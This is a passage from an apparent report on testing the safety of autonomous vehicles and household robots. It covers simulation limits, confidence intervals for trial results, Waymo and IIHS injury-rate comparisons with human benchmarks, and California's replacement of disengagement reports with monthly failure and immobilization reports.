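A simulator for collision-avoidance tests has to calculate how the car moves and where other road users go, but it rarely has to calculate what happens when objects touch, because a car that passes the test touches only the road. The car and most of the things around it are rigid, and engineers know the car's mass and how its brakes behave.

People's reactions are harder to simulate, but a collision-avoidance test has to simulate them for only a few seconds. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes an early version of such a simulation. To estimate what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over, Waymo simulated how nearby drivers would have braked or swerved, using models it had calibrated on real crashes and near-crashes. The company can also compare its simulations with recordings from its large fleet.

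A car can often make up for a moderate simulation error by leaving more room. Suppose a car in the simulator needs 13 metres to brake to a stop from 30 miles per hour. If the tyres grip 20 per cent less well on the road, the real car needs about 16 metres. It will still stop in time if it follows at a longer distance.

### Why manipulation is harder

A simulator for the kitchen robot has to get contact right. Suppose the robot holds a half-kilogram plate upright between two fingers. The plate stays in place as long as

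*2 × friction coefficient × grip force ≥ weight of the plate*

Suppose a robot holds a plate weighing about 4.9 newtons between two fingers, each pressing with 6 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, friction can support 6 newtons and the plate stays put. If the real coefficient is 20 per cent lower, at 0.4, perhaps because the plate is greasy, friction can support only 4.8 newtons and the plate slips. The robot could grip harder, but that could break a wine glass, so it has less room for error than a car that can stay farther back.

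Many things on a kitchen table also change shape. A napkin folds, leftover pasta slides off the plate, and a glass of water spills if the robot's arm stops suddenly. Sinha and colleagues list burning food among the physical consequences that are hard to model. A simulator for cooking would have to calculate heat and chemical changes as well as movement.

Waymo's rule that simulated results should err on the side of more collisions doesn't transfer easily to general-purpose robots, because the same simulator error can make a robot look worse at one task and better at another. If the simulator assumes too little friction, the robot will drop more plates in simulation than in reality. But when its arm brushes against a tall glass, the simulated glass may slide when a real one would tip over and spill. The developer would have to check the simulator separately for each kind of contact.

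Recordings are also less reusable for general-purpose robots than for cars. When Waymo tests new software on a recorded drive, most of the surrounding traffic would have moved in much the same way whatever the car did. A recording of a robot lifting a glass shows how the glass responded to one grip, but it gives little information about what would happen if a new model gripped it lower or more tightly.

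### What a number of real trials can show

Because of these problems, robot developers still rely heavily on trials with real robots. They set up a task, run the robot's policy (the learned model that turns observations into movements), and count the successes. The share of successes only estimates the true success rate, so careful developers also report a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

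A few trials give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. If a robot loads 18 of 20 plates, its observed success rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99 per cent. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to between 85 and 94 per cent. Comparing two versions takes even more trials. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 85 to 90 per cent, a developer would need about 700 trials of each version.

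Sun and colleagues' refusal rates show how far simulated and real results can differ. For the 612 real trials in which models controlled the gripper's position, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 15 to 21 per cent if the trials were independent, reasonably close to the 18 to 25 per cent in simulation. For the 252 real trials in which models controlled the joint angles, the refusal rate was 41 per cent, with an interval of 35 to 47 per cent on the same assumption. That rate is 16 percentage points above the highest simulated figure. Part of the gap may come from testing only three of the six models.

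These intervals are probably too narrow, because repeating the same five instructions many times gives little evidence of how a robot would respond to a different one. The experiment also measured refusals, which don't depend on how well a simulator handles friction. The gap could be larger for a task that does, such as loading wet plates.

### Testing inside a world model

A developer can also test a robot in a world model, much as Waymo does with its cars. The world model learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The robot's policy receives the predicted image and chooses the next movement, and the cycle repeats. Engineers don't have to specify the friction of every plate, because the world model has learned from video how plates usually behave.

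*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) is about when a result from a world-model simulator should count as evidence. It cites standards for testing driverless cars, as well as WorldGym, a 2025 system for evaluating policies inside a world model.

Such a simulator may predict too few failures because of its training data. Sinha and colleagues report that robotics researchers mostly collect and release recordings of experts succeeding at a task. A world model trained on thousands of recordings of plates reaching the rack, and very few of plates hitting the floor, may show a plate arriving safely even after a poor grip. Recording more failures would help, but Sinha and colleagues warn that collecting data on dangerous situations may endanger people. Researchers can safely record plates being dropped in an empty laboratory, but not a child running towards a knife.

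### Combining simulated and real trials

A developer doesn't have to choose between many unreliable simulated trials and a few reliable real ones. Statisticians have developed a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses the real trials to correct the simulated result. The developer runs a large number of simulated trials and repeats some of them with the real robot, matching the setup as closely as possible. The estimate is then

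*average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the matched trials*

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated table layouts. The developer recreates 100 of these layouts in a real kitchen. In those 100, the simulated robot succeeds 90 times and the real one 82 times. The developer therefore corrects the simulated rate by subtracting 8 percentage points, which gives an estimated real-world success rate of 82 per cent.

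The simulated trials don't change the estimate in this example, but they can reduce its uncertainty. With the real trials alone, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 74 to 90 per cent. If the simulated and real results disagree in only 12 of the 100 layouts, the combined interval is about 75 to 89 per cent. Getting the same precision from real trials alone would take about 29 more of them.

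If the simulated and real results disagree in 24 layouts, the combined interval widens to between 73 and 91 per cent, which is wider than it would be without the simulator. More advanced versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor simulator less weight, and with either version the developer learns how useful the simulator is.

The method works best for common outcomes, such as whether a plate reaches the rack, and helps much less with rare injuries. If a dangerous mistake happens once in 1,000 real trials, 100 matched trials will probably contain none, and the developer can't correct a simulator for an error that never appeared. The limits on speed, force and permitted objects therefore still matter after a robot does well in testing.

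### A careful adult instead of an attentive driver

To judge whether a robot is safe enough, the developer needs a pass mark as well as a success rate. For the kitchen robot, the obvious counterpart to the attentive driver is an attentive adult clearing the same table.

A developer could collect some of the data in a laboratory. Adults would carry a blunt practice knife from the table to the dishwasher while a child-sized dummy rolled into their path. Sensors would record how quickly each person reacted and how close the blade came to the dummy. The developer could then group scenarios by hazard, such as blades, hot dishes, glass and trapped fingers, and require the robot to do at least as well as an attentive adult in each group. Like Waymo, the developer could set a stricter standard where the person at risk is more vulnerable.

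Kusano and colleagues also explain how to choose useful scenarios. If the dummy starts across the room, both the adult and the robot will avoid it, and if it starts a hand's width from the blade, neither will. Most tests should fall in between, where a fast reaction and a slow one produce different results.

However, reaction time matters less for safety in a kitchen than on a road. Waymo's test covers conflicts that other people start, whereas a robot holding a knife creates much of the danger itself. A careful adult might ask a nearby child to move first, or leave the knife until last. An adult also has to know that bleach and ammonia don't mix, and a reaction-time test wouldn't show whether a robot knows this. The developer would need a second standard for these decisions, perhaps based on what a panel of adults considered acceptable. People would disagree about some cases, as they did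 when labelling instructions for the ASIMOV test.

Waymo can compare its software with a human driver because both control a car, but a general-purpose robot's body also differs from a person's. For example, a person can feel a plate starting to slip and tighten their grip, while a robot without touch sensors might notice only when the plate falls. The fairest test would compare outcomes, such as cuts, spills and broken glasses, without requiring the robot to move like a person.

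Warehouse work would be an easier place to start. Workers repeat the same tasks, employers have written procedures, and a company could record trained staff with their consent. The reference could be an alert worker who follows the site's procedure. When a robot carries crates down an aisle and someone steps out in front of it, the situation is close to driving, so a reaction-time model might need little change. Packing fragile goods would still raise the same problems as loading a dishwasher.

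### When the model, task or body changes

A developer who has done this testing will want to reuse the results. Waymo uses data from earlier releases where the driving behaviour remains relevant. In each new city, it compares the car's performance with a proven baseline and refines the software where local conditions require it (Waymo, 2025). Favarò and colleagues say Waymo may hold extra reviews after a major change to the vehicle, such as new sensors or a new base model.

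Waymo (2026) reported in July that it had begun automated driving in the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist in the car, to validate the system before driving without one. The IONIQ 5 is new to the software, but it still has four wheels and steers and brakes like other cars.

Robot bodies differ much more than cars do, and developers can now switch between them quickly. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2 models on 30 July 2026. The most capable one can control a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). A smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, runs on the robot itself without an internet connection. Parada reports that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the new robot has a very different shape, different sensors and a different number of joints.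 The announcement shows it working on three such robots, from Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen. Google DeepMind says the model can also adapt to new objects and situations.

This is an impressive way to teach a robot, but it doesn't show that the adapted robot is safe. The announcement gives no success or injury-related failure rates for the new bodies, though it refers readers to a separate safety report. The examples are training data, so the developer still has to run tests. Even after 200 separate test trials without a dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, 15 times the illustrative target for carrying knives.

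The table shows which of the kitchen robot's evidence would probably survive each kind of change, if everything else stayed the same.

| Evidence | New model | New task | New body |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of household hazards | Keep | Extend | Extend, for example with new places to trap a finger |
| Data on how careful adults do the task | Keep | Collect again | Keep, if the comparison uses outcomes |
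| Arm's stopping time and distance | Keep, if the motor controls are unchanged | Repeat for heavier loads or higher speeds | Repeat |
| Friction between fingertips and dishes | Keep | Extend to new objects | Repeat if the fingertips differ |
| Simulator's match with reality | Check again where the new model moves differently | Repeat for new kinds of contact | Repeat |
| Recognition of blades and children | Repeat | Extend to new objects and views | Repeat if the cameras differ or move |
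| Results of whole-task trials | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

Measurements of the hardware and the home are the most likely to remain valid when the model is replaced, because they don't depend on what the model has learned. Developers therefore have a practical reason to test the arm, the cameras and the learned model separately as well as together. They have to repeat the whole-task trials after every change, because a small difference in how the robot approaches a plate can change everything that follows.

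Repeating a fixed set of scenarios lets the developer compare versions directly, but the scores still need interpretation. In Waymo's 2022 evaluation, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one in a group of pedestrian scenarios. Staff found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since the software still met the acceptance criterion. Similarly, a new robot model might drop more plates because it grips gently enough not to break glasses, and the developer would have to decide which result matters more.

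A customer who adapts a model to a different arm also becomes responsible for testing it. The illustrative knife test alone would take about 100 hours of robot time, many times longer than the adaptation.

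## Comparing injury rates with a human benchmark

Tests before release are too short to measure rare injuries, so a machine's record in service is the best evidence of whether it hurts people less often than people do. Waymo publishes such a record every few months and compares it with a human benchmark, the rate of harm from people driving in the same places.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

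The comparison needs crash counts and miles driven for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's crash count comes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its mileage includes only miles its cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. A crash counts as "serious injury or worse" if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death.

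Waymo calculates the human benchmark from state records of crashes and miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaving out freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

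The human and driverless rates also have to use the same unit. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed car per 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts its own cars that crash, so the right human figure is one per 100 miles. Using one per 200 would make a driverless fleet with the same record look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

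The table shows Waymo's results for 271.3 million miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

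Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its percentages imply about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent, even if the human rate is exactly right. The reported reduction rose slightly, from 92 per cent in Waymo's update at 170 million miles to 94 per cent in Waymo (2026) at 220 million, but one or two crashes could account for that difference.

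Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. If three such crashes turned out to involve serious injuries, the reduction would be 90 per cent instead of 95. The 82 per cent figure for all injuries is more robust because it is based on roughly 180 Waymo crashes. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, it would be about 74 per cent.

The choice of human benchmark can change the result even when the cars perform much the same. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. The human benchmarks were 1.95 and 6.71, so the reduction was 71 per cent in Phoenix and 90 per cent in San Francisco. A kitchen robot would likewise look safer in homes where people have more accidents.

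### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, released its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. The study is a preprint, and it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures because no national rule requires driverless-car companies to report their mileage.

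Waymo has had to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 22 per cent of 736 incidents from several companies to be definitely or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

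Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

The IIHS figure is lower than Waymo's 95 per cent mainly because it includes any crash worth reporting, even one that only dented a door, while Waymo's covers only serious injuries and deaths. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). When both count crashes with any injury, Teoh and colleagues find a reduction of 81 per cent and Waymo finds 82 per cent.

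Those two figures come from quite different methods. Waymo counts every alleged injury and adjusts the human rate upwards. Teoh and colleagues leave out minor complaints that people probably wouldn't have reported, and make no adjustment, so their rates are much lower, at 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Both methods find a large reduction, and because they have different weaknesses, together they are better evidence than one method repeated on more miles.

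Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives 4 per cent for Austin, which matches the unrounded rates. The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, so Waymo's true rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, against 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

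The San Francisco result is harder to explain by chance, because Waymo had 25 crashes there in 16 million miles. Part of the reason might be that the human data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the denser city itself, and dense areas usually have more crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may also have affected the result.

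### Objections to the human benchmark

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a Streetsblog USA headline calls this standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a service safe. Waymo agrees that the comparison can't determine what is safe enough.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old ones, so the result might mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of cars from model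 years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Emergency braking mainly stops a car from hitting the one in front, whereas Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes is at intersections, where it had 15 when 404 were expected.

The limited conditions are a stronger objection. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drove on city streets Waymo had already mapped. The published comparison also excludes freeways and includes almost no driving in snow. Waymo replies that its human data come from the same areas. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the result holds on other roads. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results show the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

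Some differences may bias the comparisons against Waymo. In the IIHS study, 41 per cent of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers', possibly because robotaxis do more of their driving at night. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but neither comparison adjusts for the time of day.

Driverless cars also often travel with nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and 25 of those 31 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone aboard. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA. In that sample, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human-driven ones. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless share to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about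 42 per cent of the gap.

Jang's figure is about how often a crash causes an injury, so it doesn't mean that 42 per cent of Waymo's reduction in injuries per mile comes from empty cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes.

### What a record without deaths can show

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. No one died in the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, but at the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced only about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

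To work out how many miles would be enough, suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, the developer needs this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

*n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r*

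For 95 per cent confidence, the fleet has to drive without any deaths for about three times the distance in which one death would be expected, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The earlier figure of 3,000 knife transfers comes from the same rule.

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Ladkin points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that aerospace researchers had written about this problem almost 25 years before Kalra and Paddock.

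Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation, but the formula applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category without listing them separately. The required distance also depends on the benchmark. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, partly because a crash involving two drivers is counted once for each. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

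### Three million robot hours

The formula works for hours as well as miles. Suppose the developer of the kitchen robot wants to show that it causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours of work, an assumed rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 3 million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working 10 hours a day would reach that total in 300 days.

A robot that is safer than the target could still fail this test. If its true rate were half the target, it would have a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million hours without a serious injury. At a tenth of the target, the chance would be 74 per cent. If one serious injury occurred, the developer would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

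Ten hours a day is also a high estimate for a robot that only clears tables. If each worked half an hour a day, the same thousand robots would need more than 16 years.

The calculation assumes that the injury rate stays the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave less data for each comparison. If the robot's developer released a new model every 30 days and counted only the hours since the update, each version would collect 300,000 hours. Even if no serious injuries occurred in that time, the developer could rule out only rates above ten per million hours. Pooling the versions would give a more precise estimate of the fleet's past injury rate, but the model now in people's homes might be more dangerous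 than earlier ones.

Another contributor to the discussion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thinks Kalra and Paddock start from an unrealistic position, because every developer takes precautions that justify some confidence in a car before its first mile. The contributor would rather ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. A robot developer could similarly start from its tests of the arm and cameras, though it would have to justify the confidence it places in them. The contributor still finds the simple calculation useful for identifying claims that would be too strong even if nothing had changed.

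The trial homes would also have to resemble later customers' homes. If a small child were in the room for a tenth of the 3 million hours, the developer would have only 300,000 hours of evidence about that situation. If the robot's true rate near a small child were five serious injuries per million hours, five times the overall target, it would still have about a 22 per cent chance of causing none in those 300,000 hours. Koopman warns about such "risk hot-spots".

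### Hours, tasks or contacts

Miles are a good unit for comparing robotaxis with human drivers because both drive to get somewhere, and a mile is the same distance for each. Hours are less suitable for comparing robots because some work faster than others. Suppose two robots each injure someone once in every 100,000 tables they clear, but one takes 15 minutes per table and the other takes an hour. The fast robot causes 40 injuries per million hours and the slow one causes 10, even though an owner who wants a table cleared faces the same risk from both.

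A company could also lower its hourly injury rate without making the robot safer, by counting hours when the robot stands in a corner or works while the family is out. Working in an empty house does reduce the risk of injury, much as driving a robotaxi with no one inside does, but it provides little evidence about how the robot behaves around a child. The developer should therefore separately record the time the robot spends moving with a person within reach.

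Measuring injuries per contact, such as each time the robot grasps an object, would focus on the moments when many injuries happen. But if two robots moved the same plates and caused the same number of injuries, one that needed three grasps per plate would look three times as safe as one that needed only one. Contact counts would also miss dangers that don't depend on grasping, such as the robot toppling over.

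Injuries per completed task would probably be the best main figure for the kitchen robot, because a developer could compare it with the rate for an adult doing the same chore. The developer would need a separate figure for each kind of task, since the injury rate for wiping a table is a poor guide to the rate for carrying knives. The developer would also need a figure per household. If owners had the robot clear the table three times as often as they used to clear it themselves, injuries per clearing could halve while injuries per home rose by 50 per cent. Teoh and colleagues raise the same possibility for robotaxis, whose benefits could shrink or disappear if they put more traffic on the roads.

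### A human baseline for chores

Waymo could build its benchmark from existing police records and traffic estimates. The developer of a kitchen robot needs to know how many injuries people cause while clearing tables and how many tables they clear. Hospital records can help with the first number, but they leave out most small cuts, and they don't show how many tables people clear without hurting anyone.

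The developer could ask households to keep a diary. Suppose 5,000 households clear two tables a day for 100 days, and a cut needing medical treatment happens once in every 100,000 tables. The diaries would cover a million tables and record about ten such cuts. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the observed one. That precision might be good enough for treated cuts, but not for permanent injuries or deaths.

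A human benchmark is easier to calculate for workplaces, because many employers already record both injuries and hours worked. But their records usually cover whole jobs, so a warehouse would have to separate the hours its staff spend packing from the hours they spend driving forklifts.

Even with good data, an overall human injury rate could be a misleading benchmark. When people clear a table, most of the cuts they suffer are probably to their own hands, and a robot would not suffer these injuries. Suppose adults cause ten serious cuts per million tables, nine to themselves and one to somebody else. If the robot causes three, all to other people, it reduces the total by 70 per cent but triples the number to other people, who may include children. Koopman calls this kind of shift "risk transfer". The developer should report injuries to children and other bystanders separately, and compare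 them with the injuries that adults cause to the same groups.

Outsiders can calculate an injury rate only if a robot maker publishes both the number of injuries and the hours its robots worked or the tasks they did. IIHS could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other driverless-car companies publish little or no mileage. Jang's method partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. A researcher could similarly check whether burns make up a larger share of injuries from robots than of kitchen injuries in general. This comparison would show where to look for a problem, but not whether robots injure people more often.

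### Delayed harm and broken property

A car crash usually has an obvious time and place. The federal reporting rule covers crashes in which the automation was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. A similar limit for the kitchen robot would miss injuries from a splinter of glass that someone steps on the next morning, or from a cup put away with traces of bleach. The developer would need to follow up with households for days or weeks and decide in advance how to attribute an injury when both the robot and a person had handled the object.

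An injury count would miss some dangerous mistakes whose effects are delayed. If the robot left a blanket on a heater and the owner noticed in time, nobody would be hurt, but the mistake would be one of the most important events in the record. The developer would have to count such near misses separately.

Waymo's main comparison leaves out crashes that damage only property, on the grounds that injuries matter more and the data on minor damage from human drivers are poor. In 41 per cent of the reported collisions it analysed, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Light contact can do more damage in a home, where a nudge can knock a glass off a table or a laptop into the sink.

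Insurance claims would give a robot maker one measure of property damage that already exists for people. The Swiss Re study used them for Waymo, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) deals with how insurers should price the risk when a driverless car's operating conditions change. Few people would file a claim for a broken wine glass, so the developer would also have to count how many dishes the robot and people each break per thousand handled.

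## Disengagement reports and other counts of human help

An injury count leaves out the times when a person steps in before anyone gets hurt, such as when a remote operator pulls a kitchen robot's arm away from a child. For roughly a decade, California required companies testing driverless cars to report such interventions, but it dropped the requirement in 2026.

### What testers had to report

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because a failure in the technology was detected or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, switching off the mode counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

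Each company filed one report a year, covering December to November, and had to state how many miles each car drove in automated mode each month. The California DMV's form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, had one row for each disengagement, with the date, the vehicle, the type of road and who initiated it (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). The company also had to explain the cause in language a non-technical person could understand. A typical row might record that a test driver took over on a city street because the car was slow to brake for a lorry backing out of a driveway.

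### How the counts became a ranking

Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first for the year to November 2020, with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, second, with 28,520.34. Automotive Fleet had reported the 2018 results in the same way, with Waymo best at more than 11,000 miles per disengagement and Apple worst.

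The decimal places suggest far more precision than the data had. Waymo's 2020 figure was 5 per cent higher than Cruise's. If disengagements happened independently, each company would have needed about 3,200 of them to distinguish a gap that small from chance. At their 2020 rates, that would have taken each company more than 90 million miles. All the companies testing in California drove a combined total of just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026).

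Larger changes are harder to explain by chance. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reports that Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles in 2024. The group took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi service that Nuro plans with Uber and Lucid in San Francisco. That may be right, but Nuro could also have moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner, and the totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

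### Why the ranking failed

Differences in routes alone could reverse a ranking of companies by miles per disengagement. Suppose two companies use identical software that has one disengagement every 50,000 miles on freeways and one every 5,000 miles in cities, and each company drives 100,000 miles. The company that does 90 per cent of its driving on freeways would average about 26,300 miles per disengagement, almost five times the average of about 5,500 for the company that does 90 per cent in cities. Readers couldn't correct for this, because companies had to give the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove.

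Companies also differed in what they counted as a disengagement. The Robot Report notes that each was left to decide for itself. The California DMV's old rule covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A cautious company that reported every deactivation would have looked worse than a competitor that read the definition narrowly.

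The ranking also rewarded companies for intervening less. A company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait and see whether the car recovered on its own, which would make testing more dangerous. A count also gives every event the same weight. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes an October 2021 crash involving a Pony.ai test car. The automated system switched itself off, apparently because it wrongly treated a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's position, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. In a table of miles per disengagement, that shutdown would count the same as a driver taking over early as a courtesy to a cyclist.

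Finally, the reports contained little information about service without a driver. A driverless car in difficulty is more likely to stop and wait than to hand over control, so the number of takeovers falls whether or not the software has improved. Companies also had to report disengagements only for cars under testing permits. This exempted Waymo's commercial service, which by September 2025 was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The Assembly's paper says the DMV learned of stranded robotaxis only through social media and the news.

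### The case for publishing them anyway

Developers had complained for years that disengagement data were a poor measure of technical progress, as FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) reported. Defenders of the reports mostly argued that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal (2020) called them a selective snapshot but the only standardized measure of the technology available to the public in the United States. In a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, Consumer Watchdog said that crash and disengagement reports "give the public a window into the state of self-driving technology".

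That is a good argument for publishing the descriptions but a weak one for the ranking. According to RV Travel's *Self-driving vehicles log 9 million miles in a year on California roads*, regulators stressed that the reports were for transparency, not for ranking companies. A bill in the 2023–2024 session of the California Legislature would have widened the reports to include any occasion when a car needed human intervention or could not continue driving.

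Developers could still use individual takeovers to find problems, even though the total number was a poor measure of how safe the car was. Waymo, for example, used its test drivers' takeovers to find gaps in its library of test scenarios.

### What California changed in April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules abolish disengagement reports. In its statement of reasons, the DMV says it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance, and it accepted the industry's argument that many happen for discretionary or routine reasons.

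The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the annual report with monthly ones.

| Monthly report | What a company has to report | Details it has to give |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Time, coordinates and cause in plain language |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve or drive it | Minutes stopped, attempts to move it, and whether it blocked emergency crews, stood on rail tracks or was one of several stuck together |
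| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | What the system thought it was braking for, including "no recognized object" |
| Miles travelled | All automated miles on public roads | Miles for each car, with and without a test driver |

Companies had to start filing these reports 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August 2026, counting from 28 April. According to the Assembly's paper, the reports cover both testing and commercial service, except that companies report hard braking only for testing. The rules also changed crash reporting, permits and enforcement.

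The immobilization report fixes the biggest gap by covering cars with nobody inside to take over. But its definition, read literally, would cover at most about 64 of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco blackout, because after the other stops the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The DMV may intend a broader reading, since the form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way of clearing a stuck car.

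The system-failure report is narrower than the one it replaces. If a test driver takes the wheel because the software misjudged a cyclist while every part was working, the company has to decide whether the misjudgement was a malfunction. The definition includes degraded performance, so a company could argue either way. The new rule is stricter in one respect, because a company has to report every system failure even if its simulations predict that no harm would have followed.

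A robot developer should be wary of copying the word "malfunction", because it may not cover a learned model's mistakes. A robot controlled by such a model can break a wine glass by squeezing too hard even when none of its parts has failed.

### Advice or direct control

People can help a machine remotely in two ways. In remote assistance, the person gives advice and the machine still controls its own movement. California's rules define a remote assistant as someone who can give the car information, revise its goals or tell it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. In teleoperation, which the rules call remote driving, the person brakes, steers or accelerates in real time.

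For example, a remote assistant might tell a car that a lane is closed and that it may go around the cones. The car still decides when the gap in traffic is big enough. A remote driver would steer the car and would have to judge the gap from a video feed.

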